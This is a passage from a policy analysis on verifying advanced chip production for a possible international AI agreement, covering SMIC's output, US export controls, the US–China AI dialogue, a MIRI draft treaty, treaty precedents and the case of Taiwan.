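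The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had begun to intervene in the distribution of SMIC's output and were giving Huawei priority. To divide 7 nm wafers among fifteen chip designers, the authorities would need to know roughly how many wafers SMIC makes. SMIC also moves capacity between customers on its own initiative. Zhao said that it did so in the third quarter because Chinese demand was growing faster than demand elsewhere, and China provided 90.8 percent of its sales.

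Beijing could probably produce a good wafer count for SMIC within weeks if it wanted to. Counting at the other firms would take longer, and the government would have to build a staff of auditors who understand chipmaking, because it can own shares in a fab without tracking the fab's wafers.

### What Beijing may not know

Local governments start many chip projects and have badly misjudged some of them. In 2017 a district of Wuhan backed a new company, HSMC, that planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on a fab for 14 nm and later 7 nm chips. HSMC hired a former head of research at TSMC and took delivery of an immersion scanner from ASML, then used the scanner as collateral for a bank loan. The money ran out in 2020, and the local government took over the company, which never made a chip.

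That October a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, complained that firms with no experience, technology or skilled staff were rushing into chips and that some local authorities were launching projects blindly. The central government has since supervised large projects more closely. But the HSMC case shows that a company can install a scanner in an advanced fab before the central government checks whether it can use the machine. Officials running a machine register would have had trouble deciding whether the company, the district or the bank was responsible for that scanner.

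Local reports could overstate or understate what a company has. A company that wants subsidies has reason to exaggerate its progress, and the officials who backed it are inclined to believe its claims. Companies also have reason to hide any restricted machines they import. SemiAnalysis describes how buyers can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. A firm may avoid recording such moves, even for its own regulator, because the records would help American investigators.

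A plant could also help hide production by exaggerating its output. If it reported 1,000 wafers that did not exist, the directory would contain entries for some 63,000 nonexistent die sites. Somebody could later use those entries to pass off chips from an undeclared line as declared output.

### Outside checks that already exist

Foreign officials sometimes enter Chinese companies to check how they use controlled goods. Under a 2004 understanding, the US Bureau of Industry and Security asks China's commerce ministry to arrange each visit, and Chinese officials accompany the Americans. The ministry can refuse or not respond.

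In October 2022, after long delays, the Bureau said that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the company on its list of buyers it could not verify, which makes trade with American suppliers harder. After another 60 days it could move the company to its blacklist. Chinese officials then let a number of checks go ahead, and in December 2022 the Bureau took 25 Chinese companies off the unverified list. Beijing will evidently admit inspectors when the visit is narrow enough and Chinese firms would lose their suppliers if it refused.

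These visits are a weak model for monitoring a fab. An official typically confirms that a company exists and that a machine is where the buyer said it would be. A single visit cannot show how many wafers the machine processes or where it will be next month. SemiAnalysis concludes that governments should treat China's fabs as interchangeable and assume that equipment use cannot be controlled once the equipment is in the country. That assumption is reasonable for export controls, which rely on rare visits. Sealed counters and short-notice inspections would change that assumption, but Beijing has never accepted such measures in its chip plants.

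American rules reach further into foreign-owned plants. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory in China, and TSMC makes 16 nm logic in Nanjing. Until the end of 2025, all three had "validated end-user" status, which let them import approved American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. In return they accepted conditions on its use, kept records and agreed to on-site reviews.

In August 2025 the Bureau announced that it was withdrawing this status from the Korean plants, and TSMC's Nanjing fab also lost it. The Bureau said it would license what existing plants needed to keep running but did not intend to allow expansion or upgrades. The three companies then received annual approvals for 2026, so their plants depend on Washington renewing them for 2027.

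The annual approvals help monitoring in one way, because the companies have to tell the US government what they want to install. This gives Washington a fairly current picture of the machines in Nanjing, which it lacks for SN1. But the information goes to one government, not an international body, and the approvals cover none of the firms whose output is in dispute. They also work through suppliers outside China, so they will cover less if the plants turn to Chinese machines.

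### China's leverage over producers elsewhere

China could require a fab to be declared before selling it equipment. Its export control law already lets the commerce ministry demand and verify a statement of who will use a product and for what purpose. If Beijing also asked whether the plant was in the international register, the ministry could refuse a licence to any buyer whose plant was not.

This would matter most for countries that cannot buy from the usual suppliers. If Russia or another state under Western sanctions tried to build an advanced fab, Chinese toolmakers would be the obvious source of equipment. A register would have leverage over such a project only if China joined the present supplier states in backing it. As Chinese toolmakers improve, Beijing's cooperation will become more valuable.

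Minerals also give China some leverage over established producers. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced export controls on rare earths, metals used in the magnets in chip-making machines and in the compounds that polish wafers. Under the rules, the ministry would review exports for making logic chips at 14 nm and below case by case. Beijing suspended the rules a month later as part of a trade truce with Washington. They are still relevant to a monitoring agreement because they set China's threshold for advanced logic almost exactly where the American definition sets it, which would make it hard for Chinese negotiators to dismiss a 16/14 nm cut-off as an American invention.

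China would be unwise to use mineral exports to force anyone into a register. GlobalFoundries, UMC and Rapidus already operate under governments that could require them to declare their plants. If those governments refused, a Chinese embargo would look like another round of the trade war. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says that reimposing the rare-earth controls would end the truce. Quiet conditions on sales of machines to new fabs would be less provocative and easier to maintain.

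Selling on such terms would cost China little now, because its toolmakers sell mostly to Chinese fabs. It could become expensive once the toolmakers compete for customers abroad, so Beijing might find it easier to accept the condition today than in ten years.

### Reasons to refuse and reasons to accept

The Chinese government shares SMIC's objection that a list of the company's machines would show Washington where to apply further sanctions. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Officials who expect the next set of restrictions within months have good reason to keep their fabs closed to inspectors.

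Accurate inspection reports would also carry risks for Beijing, and SMIC gains from the uncertainty whether the true figure is low or high. A low figure would reveal how far behind China is and might encourage Washington to keep up the pressure, while a high one would strengthen the argument in Congress that the present controls have failed.

Chinese law would be an obstacle too. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An international inspectorate might not count as such a body, but no Chinese company would risk giving it data without permission. The legislature could make an exception for a treaty if the government wanted one.

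If an agreement also capped production, China would suspect that it was meant to preserve the American lead. Ma, writing in Global Times, quotes the industry analyst Xiang Ligang, who says that replacing foreign chips is "an unstoppable trend" whatever Washington does. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper and Xiang does not speak for the government, but the quotation reflects a common official line. A government that believes it will soon catch up has little reason to accept a cap.

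One reason for China to accept inspections is its need for foreign chipmaking machines. SMIC has equipment it could not use in 2026 because it lacked matching tools. Zhao expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028. If inspections secured reliable access to foreign machines, parts and service, that access could be worth more to Chinese industry than the secrecy it would lose. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls." Monitoring could be part of what China offers in exchange for a halt to new controls.

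Washington has not offered that trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Nvidia's H200 would remain the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could license, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He also said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for it and that China's own chips were probably many years behind. If the US government believes this, it may see no need to make concessions in return for information about SMIC.

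Reciprocity might appeal to Beijing more than trade concessions. If the same rules applied everywhere, Chinese members of the inspectorate would learn how many AI chips come out of Phoenix and Tainan, and who receives them. Epoch AI and others estimate that American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Under those rules, China would open about 11 percent of the world's advanced logic capacity to inspection in exchange for information about the other 89 percent.

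Concern about AI is another reason. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also calls for international cooperation but objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains. These positions are compatible with equal monitoring of fabs but not with monitoring that serves export controls. No Chinese official appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected fab inspections as such.

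China seems likely to refuse any arrangement that lets the United States use the data for sanctions. Its interests would still allow it to accept a separate body that applies the same rules to TSMC and Intel and does not share machine lists with member governments. Most of China's reasons to refuse concern what the United States would do with the information, and an agreement can limit some of those uses.

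### What the US–China AI dialogue has produced

China and the United States held their first official dialogue of this series on AI in September 2026, during an eighth round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Later that month, the White House announced that the next meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

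According to Beijing, the two presidents' eight-point agreement includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump wants to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it respects the American wording, which falls short of adopting it.

Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but much of it is undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not include who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

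The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. It became public through Bessent's television interview. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

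The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that a second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result, and neither has announced anything about fabs, chip counts or inspections.

Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, Bessent and He also deal with tariffs and export controls. In a future proposal on fabs, they could exchange access to a plant for access to machines without bringing in another ministry. But a quarrel over trade could end the AI talks along with the trade talks. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

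Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. An international inspectorate would presumably count as that, so the United States would need persuading as well as China.

### Why others would believe a Chinese report

Suppose China told the monitoring body that its plants start 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and an American agency believed the number was 50,000. The body would first look for foreign records that could show which figure was right.

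Scanner records would not be enough. By the middle estimate used earlier, 20,000 wafers need eight immersion scanners and 50,000 need nineteen. China has at least 340, easily enough for either output.

Sales of resist look more promising, since nearly all immersion resist comes from abroad and a fab uses some with every exposure. But stockpiling or a change in the mix of products could easily hide the resist used on the disputed 30,000 wafers. At 40 exposures each, those wafers would need 1.2 million exposures a month, which is around 3 percent of the national total of about 37 million if 340 scanners work at the same middle rate.

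National totals therefore cannot confirm China's report. Foreign records become useful when China breaks its figures down by plant and by machine. If China reported eight immersion scanners at SN1 but ASML's engineers had serviced nineteen there, the report would be false, and everyone would know which plant to investigate.

Chinese auditors could do much of the daily work, such as reading wafer codes, watching the destruction of scrap and collecting reports in Chinese from dozens of small firms. International inspectors would recheck part of that work. Nuclear monitoring works roughly this way in most countries, where a national authority keeps accounts of nuclear material and the IAEA verifies them independently.

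The body would do better to visit every plant that China says is too old to count, using the Chinese accounts to shorten each visit, than to inspect only a few. If China listed 40 such plants and two of the entries were false, inspectors would have to visit 27 to have a 90 percent chance of reaching at least one of the two. Random sampling, which works well for millions of chips, works poorly for a few dozen factories.

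China has already accepted a similar system under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997. A national authority collects declarations from chemical plants, including private ones, and international inspectors have made several hundred visits. Chemical plants, like fabs, have trade secrets. But chemical inspectors look for banned production that China says it does not want, while fab inspectors would measure an industry that China considers vital and that a rival is trying to hold back.

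TSMC's Nanjing fab would be the easiest place to test a Chinese report, because TSMC has its own records of every wafer there. Chinese auditors could count a month's wafers and submit the total before TSMC submitted its own. A match would show that the auditors can count an advanced fab's output accurately, but it would be much weaker evidence that Beijing would report honestly on SMIC, where no foreign owner keeps separate records.

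## International agreements for full coverage

A trial count at Nanjing would need only the cooperation of TSMC and Beijing. Counting wafers at all 26 advanced fabs listed earlier would need the consent of six host governments, and tracking new machines would also need the help of the Netherlands and Japan. The supplier states and allied hosts could act without China, or the United States and China could reach an agreement and bring in their partners. A large group of countries could also sign a treaty that creates its own inspectorate.

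### Which fabs each arrangement would reach

| Arrangement | Known advanced fabs it could reach | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier states and allied hosts, without China | 24 of 26 | SMIC, TSMC's Nanjing fab, China's HBM makers and Chinese-built machines |
| United States and China, with allies attached | 12 on their own territory; all 26 if every other host agrees | Any host that stays out, and countries that build their first advanced fab later |
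| Multilateral treaty with its own inspectors | All 26 if every host joins and Taiwan gets a separate arrangement; 19 without Taiwan | Countries that do not ratify, and production in the years before the treaty takes effect |

The supplier states could start soonest because they would not need a treaty. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales to communist countries through an informal committee called CoCom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, also works by consensus among governments. Since 1992 its members have agreed that, except for the five recognised nuclear powers, they will supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear plants. The states that supply chipmaking machines could adopt a similar condition and allow sales only to countries that had declared every advanced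 fab. This would give China an incentive to declare its fabs even if it stayed outside the group, although that incentive would weaken as Chinese toolmakers improved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its condition in 2008, which suggests that such a group may make exceptions for a large customer.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover SMIC, but the two countries host only about a third of the world's advanced logic capacity. For full coverage, other governments would have to admit inspectors under terms they had not negotiated. The same problem arose with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, because many of the American missiles were in Western Europe. The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with five host countries to let Soviet inspectors onto the bases.

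A multilateral treaty would give South Korea, Ireland and Israel a say in the rules and bind countries such as India that may build advanced fabs later. Its greatest risk is delay. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. A fab treaty could avoid this by taking effect once the hosts of, say, 80 percent of capacity had joined. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would be enough to meet that threshold, by the earlier estimates.

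A US–China agreement joined by allies is the smallest arrangement that could cover every known advanced fab. It is also the one that has a full written text.

### The clauses an agreement needs

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their plan, which includes monitoring chip production, aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. The table shows how their draft handles each clause that a fab agreement would need, and lists an older rule that negotiators could adapt for each.

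| Clause | Rule in the MIRI draft | Older rule to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a covered fab | Plants that make or could make AI chips; an annex would give details | The Chemical Weapons Convention ranks chemicals in three classes by risk |
| Declarations | Lists of AI chip clusters within 120 days, updated every 90 days; no timetable for fabs | The START I missile treaty exchanged coordinates and site diagrams |
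| Routine inspections | Monitoring from fabrication to installation; an annex would give methods | Inspections of commercial chemical plants |
| Inspections on request | Access within 24 hours, if the United States and China both approve; up to 20 a year in each country | Short-notice "challenge inspections" under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Protection of secrets | Precautions against leaks, but the United States and China receive all information | Confidentiality duties for IAEA staff |
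| Equipment transfers | Both governments must approve each sale | Conditions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| New construction | No separate rule | Early design declarations to the IAEA |
| Non-parties | A presumption against selling them AI chips or the machines to make them | Trade bans under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Violations | Extra monitoring and sanctions, with force as a last resort | Referral to the United Nations |
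| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of chips and chipmaking machines | 90 days' notice under the Chemical Weapons Convention |

The draft applies monitoring to plants that could make AI chips, but some of its trade rules cover any chip made at 28 nm or newer. A similar split would suit a fab agreement with the 16/14 nm cut-off proposed earlier. Inspectors would account for wafers only at plants producing at 16/14 nm or newer, while members would still report sales of machines to 28 nm plants that might later upgrade.

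The missing rule on construction would be easy to add. The IAEA once let countries declare a new plant as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 it has asked for design information as soon as a government decides to build. For fabs, an early declaration would let inspectors agree on measuring points during construction. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA also publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy and cheap to inspect, and a fab inspectorate could do the same.

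### A council of two

Under the draft, an Executive Council would make the decisions. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could add others later, most likely countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Beneath the council, a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, with one division for chip tracking and manufacturing. The council would appoint the body's director to a four-year term, renewable once, and council members would pay the regular budget.

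Both countries would have to agree to any new council decision, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. Together, they could also amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and reflects who holds power over AI. The Netherlands and South Korea might disagree, because the council would regulate their most valuable companies without giving them a vote. Offering seats to the main host and supplier countries would slow decisions but would probably get those countries to join sooner.

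The veto causes a more serious problem for inspections on request. If the United States suspected a hidden 7 nm line in Shenzhen, an inspection could go ahead only if China voted to have its own plant inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. A two-member council cannot copy that rule exactly, but it could let either member order a limited number of inspections without the other's approval.

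The limit of 20 inspections a year is reasonable for rare emergencies but too low for distinguishing older fabs from advanced ones. If inspectors had doubts about 40 Chinese plants, they would need two years to visit them all. Those visits should therefore come under routine inspections. The 24-hour notice would give an owner time to hide evidence inside the plant, but removing it would be harder because officials could watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles leaving it.

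### Halting fabs and approving machines

Under Article VI of the draft, the technical body would monitor AI chips from the fab to their installation in a data centre. Monitoring would also cover HBM plants, testing, packaging and server assembly. If monitoring at a plant was not feasible or not in place, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body declared its monitoring acceptable, but it could still make other chips.

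This clause would take away the benefit of refusing inspectors. At least on paper, SMIC could keep its wafer counts secret only by giving up AI chip production. But no advanced fab has this kind of tracking today, so on a literal reading AI chip production would stop everywhere when the agreement took effect. Restarting it would also be hard because either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Washington could block approval of SMIC's plant, and Beijing could block approval of TSMC's plant in Phoenix.

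A transition period would solve the first problem. A fab that had filed its declaration and accepted monitors at its gate could keep running for a year while inspectors installed counters. The members could reduce the second problem by publishing technical standards for approval and limiting vetoes to plants that failed to meet them.

The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could accumulate enough to race ahead after leaving the agreement. The cap is meant to allow for replacements and modest growth, but it could still cut production deeply. Suppose the world's stock is 30 million H100-equivalents and chips last five years. Replacements would take 6 million a year, whereas continued growth at 2.6-fold a year would add 48 million in the next year. A cap at replacement level would leave chipmakers with about an eighth of the output they could otherwise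 expect, and TSMC and Nvidia would oppose it much more strongly than inspections.

Under the draft, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with tracking, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent. Scher and colleagues explain this stricter rule by noting that a factory can produce chips for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. They worry that a country could join, buy a complete supply chain and then withdraw.

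The consent rule applies even to sales within one country. Applied Materials would need China's approval to sell a deposition machine to Intel, and Naura would need American approval to sell an etcher to SMIC. Neither government seems likely to accept this for every machine. The council can delegate decisions to the technical body, which could approve a yearly equipment list for each fab, much as the US government now does for foreign-owned plants in China.

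### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that governments would not sign their draft agreement, because neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They expect political will to appear if leaders come to understand the danger, but nobody can test that prediction in advance. Production monitoring has a better chance of being adopted than the draft as a whole, because governments could want to know where AI chips go without accepting that superintelligence would kill everyone.

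Scher and colleagues argue that members should agree now rather than wait for clearer evidence of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and hardware will meanwhile spread and become harder to track. The second point is strong for fabs, because a machine register that opens while China still buys scanners from ASML will be more complete than one that opens after China can make its own.

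Others may think the draft too permissive, since fabs would continue to run and a country that broke the agreement could use its existing chips immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the members dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They kept both so that people could continue using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. The agreement therefore depends heavily on inspectors noticing a violation early.

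The plan's proponents answer the charge that it would help authoritarian governments by arguing that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards. The charge is stronger against their plan to track AI researchers than against wafer counts.

They also admit that verification could leak sensitive information. The rule on sharing increases this risk because the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues think each government will insist on checking the evidence itself. But the rule would give Washington a list of SMIC's machines and give Beijing data on TSMC and Samsung. As the last section argued, China is likely to refuse any system that could guide new sanctions. One compromise would let analysts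 from both countries examine raw records inside the inspectorate's offices and take away only their conclusions about compliance.

The penalty for withdrawal is the least credible provision. A departing country would have a year to hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. For the United States, that would include the machines in Intel's fabs and TSMC's Phoenix plant. The draft's commentary acknowledges that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions, and the other members would have far less leverage over Washington or Beijing than they had over North Korea. The commentary suggests stronger measures, such as placing key infrastructure in third countries or fitting chips with locks that several governments must keep renewing. A year's notice would still be useful, because the remaining members could see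 the inspectors leave and stop sending machines.

### What Wasil and colleagues propose for fabs

The MIRI draft leaves inspection methods to an annex, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, one of which is inspecting chip factories.

Inspectors would estimate how many chips a fab could make from its floor area and its lithography machines. If they found EUV machines, they would know the fab could make the newest kinds of chips. If the agreement required security features in each chip, they would also examine sample chips, possibly midway through production. Inspectors could visit the fab periodically or stay there permanently.

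Floor area and machine counts would give only a rough estimate, since the earlier calculation for 7 nm production gave anything from two to twenty scanners for the same output. Looking for EUV machines would not help identify SMIC's 7 nm lines either. The suggestion to sample unfinished chips is more useful, because an owner would struggle to leave a security feature off some wafers if inspectors could pick any wafer carrier on the floor.

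Wasil and colleagues also list a way to defeat each method. An owner could conceal manufacturing capacity from fab inspectors, and a country could get around customs checks by making chips at home or using older ones. They recommend exercises in which one team plans a violation and another tries to catch it. Nobody appears to have published such an exercise for a fab. Running one would be a cheap way to find weaknesses before governments negotiate.

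Their paper deliberately leaves penalties and institutions to later work, whereas the MIRI draft concentrates on them. In the comparison of eight proposals by Koopmanschap and Barten, three include fab inspections and two include both production caps and export controls on fab equipment. None includes all three measures. A negotiator would have to combine the two kinds of proposal. (Agreement between these two papers is also weak evidence that the ideas are right, because Peter Barnett co-wrote both.)

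### What older treaties can lend

The INF Treaty is the best precedent for monitoring between rivals. American monitors were stationed outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for up to thirteen years, and Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk continued to make a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one, so the monitors had to distinguish legal from illegal output without entering the factory. Inspectors would have a similar task at a fab that made both phone chips and AI chips.

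The INF Treaty was easier to agree on because each superpower opened one plant to monitoring by the other. A first exchange on chips could similarly pair SMIC's SN1 in Shanghai with one of Intel's plants in Chandler, Arizona. But the superpowers owned the weapons they were limiting, while most fabs belong to companies with customers in many countries. The superpowers also eliminated the missiles covered by the treaty within three years, whereas fab monitoring has no natural end.

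The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a model for inspecting private industry. According to Wasil and colleagues, its inspectors first tour the plant and agree on a plan, then examine the equipment and check the records. They spend more time at plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. Fab inspectors could also match their scrutiny to the risk, counting every wafer on lines that make AI chips, checking other advanced lines now and then, and occasionally sampling older fabs.

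The convention also shows how domestic law can slow or weaken a treaty. The United States ratified it in 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until 1998, and inspectors first entered American commercial plants in 2000. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibits inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A similar rule would prevent foreign laboratories from examining wafers for finned transistors, so a fab agreement should name approved laboratories in each host country.

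The IAEA has the most developed system for continuous monitoring. It covers more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. The treaty text is short because the agency works out the details with each country and plant. That approach would suit fabs, whose layouts and processes differ.

But the IAEA is a poor model for inspecting great powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, and each of them lets the agency choose only from facilities it has volunteered. A fab agreement on those terms would exempt the United States, which hosts 10 of the 26 fabs, and China, whose output is the most disputed. The IAEA also looks mainly for diversion to weapons, which countries that want reactors usually say they do not want. Legal chips, however, can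 become part of a violation simply because someone installs too many in one place. A fab agreement therefore has to connect to rules on who may own and use the chips.

### Taiwan

Taiwan hosts seven of the 26 fabs and about 45 percent of advanced capacity, but most governments do not recognise it as a state and it cannot join most treaties. Under the MIRI draft, only members may operate the plants that make AI chips, and suppliers would by default refuse to sell equipment to anyone outside a member state. If the agreement treated Taiwan as a non-party, TSMC would lose access to new machines because its host government could not sign.

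Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, a year before the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing. Taiwan then lost its place in the IAEA, but the agency continued inspections under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan says it still considers itself bound by the treaty's principles.

For fabs, Taiwan could declare that it would follow the rules and pass a law requiring TSMC and UMC to admit inspectors. It could then sign an agreement with the monitoring body and the United States covering access, secrecy and disputes. The Netherlands and Japan could support the agreement by making sales of chipmaking machines conditional on compliance. The United States had comparable leverage in the nuclear case because it supplied reactors and fuel.

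The arrangement was imperfect. Taiwan pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1964 until 1988, and was under international inspection for most of that time. The programme ended after a senior scientist defected to the United States and Washington forced Taiwan to shut down a research reactor. Because an insider and a powerful supplier were decisive, a fab agreement for Taiwan should protect whistleblowers and involve the suppliers.

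Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. When it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's earlier signature illegal and void, although it has tolerated IAEA inspections there. It would probably object that a new fab agreement with Taiwan's signature would treat the island as a state, and that an American signature would give Washington a formal role there. Beijing might insist that only it could consent to inspections in Taiwan, but it could not give inspectors access because it does not govern the island.

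The IAEA's agreement was also easier for China to tolerate because it was already in place when China joined the agency in 1984. But more recent arrangements also avoid the question of statehood. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", less than a month after China became a member. In 2014 the United States renewed its nuclear cooperation with Taiwan through the two unofficial offices that stand in for embassies, and that agreement also relies on IAEA safeguards. A fab agreement could use the same offices and omit any reference to sovereignty.

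Beijing has some reason to accept such wording. If inspections excluded Taiwan, inspectors could not tell China how many AI chips American companies receive from their main source. Beijing also benefited from nuclear inspections in Taiwan, since it did not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons.

Taiwan would not want mainland officials inside TSMC's fabs, where they could learn about processes and locate power lines and other weak points. It would need to be able to reject individual inspectors, a right the IAEA gives countries. Taiwan would also object to the rule giving all monitoring data to Beijing.

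The draft's rule on force is most dangerous for Taiwan. As a last resort, a member could seize or destroy AI hardware if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The draft forbids using this as a pretext for acquiring territory, but Beijing already claims Taiwan as its territory and could deny that the ban applied. An agreement covering Taiwan should rule out all military action there and send disputes back to the inspectorate.

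### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement. They compare this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The stages for fabs could look like this. The timings on the right come from earlier agreements and are only a rough guide.

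| Stage | Participants | What it could verify | How long comparable work took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial audit | One fab owner and an outside auditor | How many wafers a working fab fails to account for | Countries ran practice inspections at chemical plants for several years before signing the convention |
| Allied register | Supplier states and allied hosts | Machines and wafers at up to 24 of the 26 fabs, plus most HBM | Nuclear suppliers published their guidelines about four years after India's 1974 test |
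| Paired inspections | The United States and China | Declared output at one or two plants in each country | INF talks took six years; inspections began seven months after signature |
| Full agreement | All hosts, with a separate arrangement for Taiwan | All declared fabs, and suspected plants on request | Work on the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 13 years, with four more before it took effect |

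The trial audit could start immediately, and an allied register could follow within a couple of years if the supplier states gave it priority. From the start, the allies should keep the register separate from their sanctions, or China will probably refuse the later stages.

Paired inspections would be the first stage in which foreign monitors checked SMIC's wafer counts, though they would not show what happened at China's other plants. They would also show whether the two governments could agree on counting rules, admit each other's monitors and settle small disputes without ending the arrangement.

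Negotiations can go faster when there are earlier rules to reuse. The New START missile treaty took about a year to negotiate, from 2009 to 2010, partly because both sides had used the definitions and inspection methods of START I for years. An allied register with a published definition of an advanced fab could save time in the same way.

If a fab treaty took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would take effect around 2043. By then, foreign toolmakers' records might be little use. A two-country agreement that took as long as the INF Treaty would be ready around 2033, which is still late if Chinese firms produce scanners in volume by 2030. Governments should therefore set up the machine register before they settle the hardest political questions, even if it covers only foreign-made machines at first.

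Current US–China talks have not reached the first step on this path. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think new American chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal will test the truce.

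The two governments could still make a modest start through the incident channel by agreeing that each side should report any large theft of AI chips or the discovery of a false customer like Sophgo. This would not require either government to open a fab to inspection, and it would make them decide what information about chip production they are willing to exchange.
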